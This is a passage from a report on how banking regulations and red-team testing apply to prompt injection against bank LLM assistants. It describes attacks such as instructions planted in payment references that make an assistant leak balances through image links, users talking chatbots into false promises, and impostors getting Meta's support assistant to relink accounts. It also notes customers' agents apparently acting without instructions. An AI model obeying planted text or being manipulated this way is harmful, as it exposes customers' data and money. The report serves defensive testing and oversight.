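A supplier's contract may set a deadline for telling the bank about an attack, but the bank must also work out whether it has to tell anyone else. Regulators wrote most security rules with intruders in mind, such as someone who steals a password or exploits a software flaw. In a prompt injection, the assistant uses only the access it already has, so there is no break-in.

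Regulators know about the technique. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers, said attackers could use prompt injection to "manipulate outputs or retrieve sensitive information", according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center*. But much official advice is still about intruders. According to Orrick's *OCC highlights AI as both cyber threat and defensive tool* (2026), the OCC noted in its spring risk report that banks with measures such as multifactor authentication and timely software patches would cope better with AI-enabled attacks. Neither measure would stop text planted in a payment reference, because the customer has logged in properly and there may be no conventional software flaw to patch.

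### When a manipulated reply counts as a security event

The US interagency information security standards cover unauthorized access to or use of customer information that could cause a customer substantial harm or inconvenience, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). They apply however the attacker gets the information, so they cover an assistant that gives a stranger someone's balance. They do not cover a false promise to waive a fee, even if the customer tricked the assistant into making it, because no customer information has leaked.

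Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, is broader. It applies to companies the department licenses or charters, including state-chartered banks and many foreign banks' branches, but generally not to national banks. It defines a "cybersecurity event" as any act or attempt, successful or not, to gain unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse an information system or the information on it. Jailbreaking an assistant is arguably misuse, so even a failed attempt would count. On that reading, a popular assistant could have hundreds of events a day, although the bank would have to report very few of them.

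In October 2024, the department published a letter explaining how Part 500 applies to AI, without adding any duties. Much of the letter is about criminals who use AI, for example to fake an executive's voice. Its most relevant advice for assistants is that firms should consider monitoring for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract nonpublic information. This could catch a user who types hostile questions, but to catch planted text, the bank would also need to monitor what the assistant's tools return and what the assistant sends out.

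Under DORA, an event is an incident only if it both compromises the security of network and information systems and harms the bank's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. A leaked balance clearly harms confidentiality, and a system's security is arguably compromised if it follows a stranger's instructions. A false promise about a fee probably falls outside the definition, since the bank's records remain correct and its services keep running.

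### Threat-led penetration tests

In an ordinary penetration test, specialists try to break into an agreed set of systems. Part 500 requires at least one a year, from both inside and outside the company's systems. A threat-led test is more realistic, because the testers imitate attackers who might target that bank. They work on live systems, and most of the staff defending those systems don't know about the test.

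DORA requires these tests only of institutions that the authorities select, which are mainly the largest and most systemically important. They must normally run one at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval. The test covers several or all of the bank's critical or important functions and works as follows:

1. A small control team inside the bank plans the test in secret, and the authority approves the scope.
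2. An outside threat intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and how, and develops scenarios.
3. Testers spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry out the scenarios. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers. Other banks may use their own staff but must hire outsiders for every third test.
4. The testers and defenders write up what they did, then go through the attack together.
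5. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

The authority then issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, so that authorities elsewhere in the EU can accept it. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure.

Britain's equivalent is CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014. The law sets no fixed interval between tests. The PRA or FCA asks a firm to do one as part of its supervision, and the largest firms can expect a test every few years. The firm hires one accredited company for threat intelligence and another for the attack. Supervisors agree the scope, see the intelligence and test reports, and follow up on the firm's plan to fix what the testers found. The regulators publish common weaknesses from these tests without naming the firms.

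There appears to be no public evidence that testers in either scheme have attacked a bank's LLM assistant, but individual results are confidential, so it may have happened. The rules allow such tests. A payments assistant could well fall within DORA's scope if it supports a critical function, though an information assistant rarely would.

Even with the assistant in scope, a threat-led test may reveal little about it. If the testers' goal is to gain control of the payment system and a few attempts on the assistant fail, they may go back to sending employees fake emails. Their report would show whether the bank noticed an intruder, but not how often the assistant follows planted instructions. The bank may also replace the LLM several times in the three years between tests. DORA separately requires at least yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions, and these suit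 assistants better.

### Forty leaked balances and four deadlines

Suppose an attacker sends one-cent payments to 3,000 of a bank's customers, with instructions for the bank's account assistant in the payment reference. Over a weekend, 40 of the customers ask the assistant about recent transactions. Each time, the assistant reads the reference, follows the instructions and adds an image to its reply. The image's web address contains the customer's name and balance, so when the app loads the image, it sends both to the attacker's server. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the bank's security staff confirm what happened and turn off the transaction tool. The attacker has taken no money and never logged in.

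To compare the rules, suppose this happens to two banks, one chartered by New York and one in Ireland, with 40 customers affected at each.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Must the bank report the 40 balances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | The bank determines that an incident has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, material disruption | 36 hours, to its main federal regulator | No |
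| New York Part 500 | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| DORA | The bank becomes aware of the incident, then classifies it as major | First notice within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report within a month of the second | Unclear |
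| GDPR | The bank becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, to the data protection authority | Yes |

The leak is a "computer-security incident" under the 36-hour rule because it harms the confidentiality of information. But the bank must report it only if it materially disrupts or degrades important operations, or is reasonably likely to. Leaking forty balances doesn't do that, and neither does turning off one tool while the app and phone lines still work. Even a much larger leak might go unreported under this rule, because the test is disruption, not the number of people whose data leaked.

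American banks also have older guidance on responding to data leaks, attached to the information security standards. A bank should notify its regulator as soon as possible about unauthorized access to "sensitive customer information", however few customers are affected. The term covers a name, address or phone number combined with something like an account number or password, but not a name with only a balance. If the image's address had also contained full account numbers, the bank should have told its regulator, and should have warned the 40 customers if misuse had occurred or was reasonably possible.

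The same detail could also trigger New York's reporting deadline. An incident is reportable under Part 500 if the bank must notify another government or supervisory body, if it is reasonably likely to materially harm normal operations, or if it involves ransomware in a material part of the bank's systems. The 40 balances alone meet none of these conditions. If the account numbers were included, the bank's notice to its federal regulator would probably require it to notify New York too.

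DORA is harder to apply. An incident is major if it affects critical services and involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to systems that may lead to data losses. The Irish bank could argue that the attacker only sent payments and never had access to its systems. A supervisor could reply that the attacker used the assistant to obtain records that were otherwise inaccessible. On the supervisor's reading, one leaked balance could be enough to make the incident major.

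An incident that affects critical services can also be major if it meets two of several other thresholds. Forty customers are far below the threshold of 100,000, and almost certainly below the alternative of 10% of the service's customers. But the incident would meet two thresholds if the customers were in both Ireland and Germany and it cost the bank more than €100,000, which outside investigators could easily charge. Reporting is the safer course, since the bank can reclassify the incident later. If the bank classifies it as major at noon on Monday, the first notice is due by 4 p.m.

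The GDPR covers any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The bank doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, but here a criminal has names and balances that would make a call impersonating the bank more convincing. The report is therefore due within 72 hours, by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The bank must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high, and should probably warn them even if it isn't. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, but the current rules apply until that becomes law. Britain also has a 72-hour deadline.

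If a bank never notices the leak, these reporting deadlines may not start. If its logs contain only the visible chat, staff would see 40 customers asking ordinary questions and getting answers that look ordinary.

The chat supplier may notice an incident first, but the 36-hour rule would not necessarily require it to tell the bank. According to the OCC, a service provider must notify its bank customers of a computer-security incident that materially disrupts or degrades their services, or is reasonably likely to do so, for four hours or more. A chatbot that leaks balances while running normally may not meet that test. The GDPR requires a supplier that processes personal data for a bank to report a breach to the bank without undue delay, but an American bank may have to rely on its contract with the supplier for such notice.

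### Customers' own agents

Outside AI agents make it harder to define unauthorised access. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major American banks were finding these agents in customers' accounts, usually because the customers had given the agents their passwords. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent.

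These accounts come from unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) also reported that banks had detected agents, though it may have relied on the same sources.

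There is better evidence that banks have restricted agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's block on an earnings call on 13 October. A spokesperson confirmed to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, that the bank turns away agents that use customers' passwords. Citi said it does not let outside agents log in or make transactions (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America indicated in a CNBC interview on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. The report that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents comes from Mills's unnamed sources.

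Despite the restrictions, JPMorgan and Citi support sharing data through open banking providers, which customers can authorise without giving an agent their password. At Citi, this access is read-only. Security is probably not the banks' only motive for the restrictions. Albu notes that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

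Suppose a customer gives an agent their password so it can check their balance every hour, which the bank's terms forbid. A bank that detects thousands of these logins could reasonably decide either way on whether they are "unauthorized access" under Part 500. None would normally need a report within 36 hours. If a thief takes over the agent and empties the account, the access is much easier to call unauthorized.

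Under the operational resilience component of the OCC's November framework for examiners, a bank's plans for detecting, containing and recovering from failures may cover external agents that "interact through bank channels", according to Morrison Foerster. For example, a bank could practise cutting off one compromised agent service without locking its customers out of their accounts. Mills reports that some banks are already planning how to secure accounts or restore customers' access quickly after a serious incident.

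Agents could also identify themselves. Meta, whose personal agent Muse can give guidance on customers' finances, told Hong that it was developing a protocol called Poppy with the AI company Sierra. An agent would use Poppy to show a bank that it was acting with a customer's permission. Banks would still need to detect agents that pose as people, because a thief's agent could log in with a stolen password and not use the protocol.

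In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform, where the agents can analyse portfolios and prepare trades. According to Hong, customers must approve each trade, and the agents cannot make payments or withdraw money. An agent that followed instructions planted in text it read could therefore not send a customer's savings to a thief, but it could still reveal the customer's holdings or propose a bad trade.

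## Running a red-team test that a supervisor can rely on

A penetration test may barely touch a bank's assistant, so the bank also needs a red-team test, in which people or software deliberately try to make the assistant fail. A supervisor can rely on the results only if the record shows who attacked, what they had access to, how many times they tried and what the bank counted as a failure. The test has seven steps:

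1. Name the harms the assistant could cause.
2. Decide what counts as a failure.
3. Choose the attackers and what they can see and reach.
4. Attack the whole assistant, in long conversations as well as short ones.
5. Score the results.
6. Fix the weaknesses and test again.
7. Repeat the test whenever the LLM or another important part changes.

The bank should finish the first three steps before the first attack. Otherwise it may be tempted to redefine an awkward result as acceptable.

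### Harms and failures

The harms depend on what the assistant can do, and range from a false promise about a fee to a payment to a thief. Each harm needs a definition precise enough that two testers would agree on whether it occurred. "The assistant handles payments unsafely" is too vague, but testers can check the logs for "a request to pay someone the customer did not name". If the payment system blocks such a request, no money moves, but the assistant still followed the attacker's instructions and only one control prevented the theft. The bank should count this separately from a completed theft and from an attack that the assistant ignored.

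The bank also needs to test ordinary requests, because an assistant that refused everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The bank can estimate how often the assistant turns away honest customers by sending it a few hundred harmless requests.

Ordinary questions are a good starting point for attacks too. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) built its test set by taking questions from financial institutions' FAQ pages and having an LLM rewrite them with a harmful purpose. Three experts in financial regulation then removed the poor ones and checked that the rest were realistic. A bank could do the same with its own FAQ page.

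### Attackers and their access

The test should cover attacks by customers, impostors and outsiders who plant instructions in data the AI reads. The outsiders may be the most dangerous. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in outside data. When the goal was to make an agent take a prohibited action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

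The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies each reply and adjusts the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the LLM of its real task. Fixed attacks beat defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time.

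People were still better attackers than software in that study. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The researchers left out their benchmark's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, so these rates don't predict how a bank's assistant would perform. They still show that a good score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security.

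The latest models are much more resistant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks people had devised in an earlier competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the agents, but in 87% of scenarios when it ran them itself. It resisted the full 320 of its own attempts in only 66%. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, withstood the full attack in just 1% of scenarios.

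The researchers switched off Gemini's external filters and chose harmless goals, such as getting a tutoring assistant to record someone's blood pressure, which a model has less reason to find suspicious than a transfer to a stranger. A complete banking assistant might therefore resist attacks better. But the same model looked perfect or merely good depending on who attacked it, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

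A bank should test the assistant with both people and software, and at least some of the people should come from outside the team that built it. The testers should know how the guardrails work, because a patient attacker may work this out too. If an LLM plays the attacker, the bank must check that it actually attacks. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) avoided heavily safety-trained models for this role because they often refused to play a fraudster, which would have made the banking agents look safer than they were.

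### The whole assistant, over many turns

Testers should attack the version that customers will use, with the same LLM, standing instructions, documents, tools and guardrails, but connected to invented accounts.

Pai and Xian tested four agents in a simulated bank with 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools for work such as changing a PIN or transferring money. An LLM played the fraudster in 107 tasks, and each agent handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of them safely. All four did worst when the caller wanted to move criminals' money through an account, and none handled more than two of those nine tasks safely.

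The best of the four agents had received the relevant policy documents automatically. When it had to find the right policy itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. A test that left out the bank's document search would have missed this weakness. The results are preliminary, and each task ran only once. A score of 58% on 107 tasks has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the ranking of the agents could easily change.

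Longer conversations give attackers more chances. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports a test of nine fairly small models on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. Between 53% and 92% of the prompts succeeded on the first try, depending on the model. An attacking LLM then continued the conversations that had failed, and by the fifth round the overall success rates had risen to between 80% and 99.5%. The model with the lowest initial rate went from 53% to 96%.

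Banks should expect lower rates, since the researchers had instructed the models to play a former "black-hat trader" who explains financial crimes without moral judgement. The increase over five rounds is more relevant. A tester who sends only one message would miss most of it, along with any gradual weakening of the model's safeguards.

A test can also stop too early for the harm to happen. In a scenario from *GreyZone* (2026), a note on an invoice was meant to redirect a bill payment to a thief. The testing software sent no further message from the customer, and the run ended before the banking assistant submitted any payment. The attack was therefore counted as unsuccessful, but the test did not show what would have happened if the customer had replied "yes, go ahead".

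### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

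If attempts succeed at the 1% limit, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table shows how this risk changes with the size of the test.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that 100 attempts succeed at least once, if the true rate is at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
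| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Software can make 6,000 attempts fairly cheaply, but people can't, which is another reason to have the payment system itself block unapproved payees.

If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The bank can't fix that weakness and then report 299 clean attempts, because the fix creates a different system that nobody has tested.

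These calculations are valid only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are, because testers often reword the same idea. If 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and all ten wordings tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent attempts would. The upper limit is then closer to 10% than 1%. The bank should report how many different approaches it tried as well as the total number of attempts.

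Real attackers also break the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, because they learn from earlier attempts. The attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant chance of success, it would have succeeded in about 26% within 320 attempts, but it succeeded in 34%. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect from agents that share notes. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ can therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

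An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who needed 100 attempts to rob one customer might therefore need only two to rob the next.

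An average can also hide the worst cases. In the same competition, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in every scenario. Both models are now old, but the competition has continued with newer ones, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. A bank should report a separate result for each harm, so that a thousand failed attempts to get a fee waived don't hide three successful thefts.

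The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the 2025 competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which could each contain many attempts. A bank could make its assistant look about four times safer by counting attempts instead of sessions.

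### Errors by an automated grader

Nobody can read thousands of long conversations, so testers often have a second LLM decide which attacks succeeded. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a true rate of 1%. A grader that catches eight of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures will report about 28 successes, or 2.8%.

People can remove the false alarms by reading those 28 conversations, but they won't find the two missed successes unless they also read conversations that the grader passed. Even if they read a random 300 of those and find no mistakes, up to about 1% of the passed conversations could still contain a missed success, which would be about as many as the total number of real successes.

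Successful attacks that the grader misses are most misleading when the reported result is zero. If a grader catches only half of all successful attacks, a result of 0 in 300 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%.

Pai and Xian call it a "false-safe" grade when a grader marks an unsafe response as safe. For example, a grader might notice that an agent politely refused a transfer but miss that it had first read out the customer's contact details. Their published results rely only on an LLM grader, so the four agents they tested may be less secure than reported.

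An attacking program can also learn to get high scores from the grader without beating the assistant. In one of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

For a bank, it is best to use an LLM grader as little as possible. Ordinary software can check the payment log for a transfer to the wrong person, or search replies for an invented account number that should never appear. Dziemian and colleagues used such checks in most scenarios to see whether an agent had taken the harmful action, and used an LLM to judge whether its reply hid the action from the user. Recognising a false promise about a fee still requires an LLM or a person.

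The bank should also score the severity of each failure, because a wrongly confirmed £5 refund and an emptied account both count as successful attacks. Dimino and colleagues combine severity, disclaimers and disagreement between graders into one number. They reduce the penalty for a harmful answer by at most a fifth if it includes a legal or ethical disclaimer, which seems sensible. But a combined score is hard to interpret, and a supervisor will probably find separate counts of low, medium and severe failures more useful.

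### Fixing, retesting and repeating

Testers should first look for a fix in ordinary software, which is much more dependable than rewording the model's instructions. Filters fall between the two in dependability. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four attack detectors they tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, though they still considered detectors useful for stopping less skilled attackers.

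The retest after a fix should include both the attacks that worked before and new ones. If the testers only repeat the old attacks, a filter that blocks the exact wording of those attacks will look like a complete fix. Keeping some attacks secret from the developers prevents them from designing the fix around those attacks. The bank should also keep the results from before the fix, since they show a supervisor that the test was hard enough to find problems.

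The bank should repeat the full test before it switches to a new version of the LLM or adds a tool. A smaller set of attacks may be enough after a minor change to the instructions. The bank also needs to run the full test on a regular schedule, even if nothing changes, because attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when a copy of itself ran the attack, but in only 34% when the newer Gemini 4 Argon did.

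### What the voluntary standards ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions for each. It suggests red-team tests of how well a system resists prompt injection, including instructions planted in outside data. NIST says that the quality of the results depends on the red team's expertise, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

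The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit body backed by financial firms, adapted NIST's wider AI framework for the financial sector. Its framework, released in February 2026, has 230 control objectives, and a firm determines which ones apply based on how far it has adopted AI. The framework is useful for fitting a red-team test into a bank's other controls, but it does not provide a design for the test.

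The guardrails handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore recommends red-team exercises during development, before launch and periodically afterwards, often run by a team that did not build the system. It advises banks to decide which harms concern them most, build a large set of hostile prompts and make it gradually more complex. They should also try unexpected inputs, consider measuring how well performance holds up, and use software to generate more attacks.

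The handbook leaves data leaks and cybersecurity to other committees of the association, which is an important gap for account assistants, though it does mention privacy breaches as a possible target for red teams. Neither the handbook nor NIST gives a minimum number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. A bank could follow the handbook with 50 prompts or 5,000, so a supervisor learns very little from a statement that the bank "conducted red teaming in line with" any of these documents.

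### A one-page evidence summary

A supervisor needs the records behind a result to check it. *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, a Singaporean checklist, lists evidence that companies should provide, such as version histories, logs of inputs and outputs, and repeated runs of the same input. The summary can refer to these records and fit on one page. The example below is for an imaginary payments assistant.

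| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Payments assistant 4.2, with the LLM version, instructions, tools and guardrails planned for launch |
| Harm | Theft through planted text |
| Failure | The payment system sends money to someone the customer did not name. Blocked requests count separately. |
| Attackers | Four outside testers for ten days and one automated attacker, all told how the guardrails work |
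| Access | Could plant text in payment references and PDFs, but could not log in |
| Conversations | Up to 30 turns, including the customer's confirmation |
| First result | 600 attempts: 1 payment sent, 5 requests blocked |
| Fix | The payment system now rejects any payee the customer has not approved outside the chat |
| Retest | 600 new attempts using 60 approaches: no payments sent, 4 requests blocked |
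| Uncertainty | 95% upper limit of 0.5% if all attempts were independent, or about 5% if only the 60 approaches were |
| Grading | Software checked the payment log for every attempt, and two people read 100 random conversations |
| Ordinary requests | Wrongly refused 7 of 400 |
| Not tested | Voice, and languages other than English |
| Remaining risk | The head of retail payments accepted it on 20 November 2026, with a limit of £250 per payment |
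| Next full test | Before any change of LLM, and no later than 1 March 2027 |
| Records | Location of the transcripts, attack set, logs and grading instructions, and the name of the person who can provide them |

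## Which adversarial failures the existing rules catch and which they miss

Few of the rules require a bank to run a red-team test. Most deal with a harmful reply or payment after it has happened. The table applies the rules in force on 5 December 2026 to the main adversarial failures, and some of its answers are judgements.

| Failure | Does a rule forbid the outcome? | Must the bank look for it before launch? | Would anyone outside the bank learn of it? | Who bears the loss? |
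|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes a false promise | Yes, if it misleads an honest customer. Mostly no, if the customer engineered it. | No specific duty | Only if the customer complains, sues or posts the chat online | The bank, if the customer reasonably relied on the promise |
| It discloses another customer's data | Yes, under privacy and security law | Partly, through general duties to test security | In the EU and Britain, usually. In the US, it depends on the kind of data. | The person whose data leaked, though the bank may owe fines or compensation |
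| It reveals the bank's own secrets | Generally no | No | Probably not | The bank |
| Planted text makes it show a fraudulent request | The attacker commits fraud. The bank has only general security and consumer duties. | Partly, through the same security duties | The customer may report a fraud without connecting it with the assistant | In the US, often the customer who tapped "confirm" |
| It makes an unauthorized payment | Yes, under payments law | Partly, through security and resilience testing | The customer will probably notice, but a supervisor may not hear of a small case | Usually the bank |
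| Gradual erosion ends in a product recommendation | Yes, if it becomes regulated advice | No specific duty | Rarely, unless the investment loses money | The customer at first, then the bank if a complaint succeeds |

The existing rules protect the bank's own secrets least. A scoring formula is not personal data, and revealing it misleads nobody, so privacy and consumer law do little to protect it. Trade secret law may give the bank a claim against whoever extracted the formula, but it does not require the bank to test for leaks. Leal (2026), in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, warned that fraud rings could use the same prompts as the test. A ring that knew how much weight the bank gives to payment history could design false applicants to pass the bank's scoring.

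Gradual erosion is also hard to catch, because the customer may be pleased with the recommendation and complain only when the fund falls three years later. By then, the bank may have deleted the chat.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Outcome rules cover most harm to customers, but only after it happens. A bank that deploys an untested assistant breaks no consumer law until the assistant treats a customer badly. The GDPR is an exception because it requires a bank to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before it starts, but this duty applies only to personal data. An information assistant with no customer records could promise thousands of people a fee waiver, and the GDPR might never have required the bank to test it with hostile questions.

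Validation based on average accuracy misses rare failures that an attacker can repeat. In May 2026, for example, attackers pretended to be locked-out Instagram users and told Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses (Krebs on Security, 2026). Instructions for doing this then circulated on Telegram. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) put the number of accounts at tens of thousands. A good average score on ordinary support chats would not have ruled out this failure.

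Banks sometimes validate models against adversaries. For example, criminals change their methods to evade fraud-detection models, and validators can measure how much fraud the models miss. Customers report stolen payments, which gives the bank a steady supply of confirmed failures to learn from. Banks can't expect the same supply for chatbots, because few people who get a chatbot to reveal a scoring formula report it.

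An American Banker opinion piece calls traditional validation before launch "nearly impossible" for tools that keep changing. That is fair if validation means checking every possible conversation, but too pessimistic for narrower questions, such as whether text in a payment reference can trigger a transfer.

Consumer law protects people who are deceived, so it fits poorly when the customer is the manipulator. A customer who spends an hour getting an assistant to make a false promise has not been misled by it. But Regulation E still protects the innocent account holder when an impostor manipulates a payments assistant. The gap mainly concerns customers acting for themselves, and the bank bears most of the direct cost. Honest customers can still be harmed if they happen to use similar words and trigger the same failure.

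Security rules are designed around intrusions, but an attack carried out through conversation may not involve one. In the Meta attacks, nobody breached a back-end database, according to a security blog cited by Krebs on Security. The assistant had permission to add email addresses and did so for the wrong people.

Conventional security still catches some of these attacks. The attackers said their method failed against accounts with multifactor authentication. Positive Security found a partly conventional flaw in a business bank's chatbot: the bank's website ran code that appeared in the assistant's replies. A competent penetration tester would look for that, and the researcher confirmed the weakness within two minutes of using the chatbot. The bank at first classified it as a problem that could affect only the user who typed the code, but a stranger could plant the code in a payment reference.

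### The customer who talks an assistant into a 0% loan

Suppose a bank charges 8% a year on personal loans. On $10,000 repaid monthly over five years, the interest comes to about $2,170. A customer instructs the bank's assistant to agree with everything they say, then asks, "So you're lending me $10,000 at 0%?" The assistant replies, "Yes, that's agreed." The customer takes a screenshot of the last two messages and demands the loan.

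In a similar case in December 2023, a ChatGPT-powered chatbot at a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a user named Chris Bakke had told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Nobody enforced the deal, according to Above the Law's *Keep Your Firm Far Away From Whatever AI Chevy Was Using* (2024), which put the loss on such a contract at about $56,000.

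The bank would not win the dispute merely because software made the promise. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies in every American state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract.

Lack of authority is a better defence. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) explains that a chatbot can't legally be a company's agent, because it is not a person, but it can be an "instrumentality", a tool through which the company acts. The paper uses an example from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop on credit and the dog begins making trips on its own. The owner must pay for the beer from those trips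 too, because the shopkeeper had no way of knowing that he hadn't sent the dog.

Similarly, a promise that nobody at the bank approved could bind the bank if a customer could reasonably believe the assistant was meant to make such promises. This is plausible for an assistant that takes loan applications and quotes rates, but much less so for one that the bank presents as a guide to its fees.

The shopkeeper acted in good faith, but the customer in the loan example wrote the instruction that produced the promise. Helms and colleagues see "almost no chance" that a court would enforce an agreement obtained this way.

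The bank could also argue mistake. American courts may release a party from a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption and the other side knew of the mistake or caused it, and the manipulative customer did both. However, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* assigns the risk of a mistake to a party that knew its knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. A customer's lawyer could argue that the bank knew LLMs make false statements and launched one anyway. This argument would be much stronger coming from an honest customer.

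The Singapore Court of Appeal considered automated mistakes more fully in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program run by the trading company B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and a majority of the court held it liable for doing so.

The majority said that a mistake makes a contract void at common law only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knew of it, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious. Because computer programs had made the trades, the judges looked at what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the trades. They found that the programmer had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake.

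A bank would find it easier to prove what its customer knew, because a person typed the messages, but it could find it harder to show that its mistake concerned a term of the contract. The majority held that the buyers were mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the price. By the same reasoning, the bank was mistaken about its chatbot, not about the interest rate. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument from a customer who caused the error. But the judgment concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to LLMs.

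*Algorithmic Contracts* reports that Lord Mance, in dissent, asked what would have been obvious to a reasonable person. Selling a car for $1 is an obvious mistake, but offering a loan at 0% is a less obvious one because lenders sometimes do that as a promotion.

The UN's trade law body, UNCITRAL, has drafted a model law on automated contracts for countries to adopt. It attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

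The second condition clearly fits the manipulative customer. The first is harder for the bank to meet, since by 2026 any bank could expect people to try to talk its assistant into false promises. The customer could also use a red-team report that recorded the weakness to show that the bank had expected this exact failure. The article therefore gives banks a small reason not to test, although they could still argue under general contract law that the customer acted in bad faith.

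### Customers who are neither tricksters nor victims

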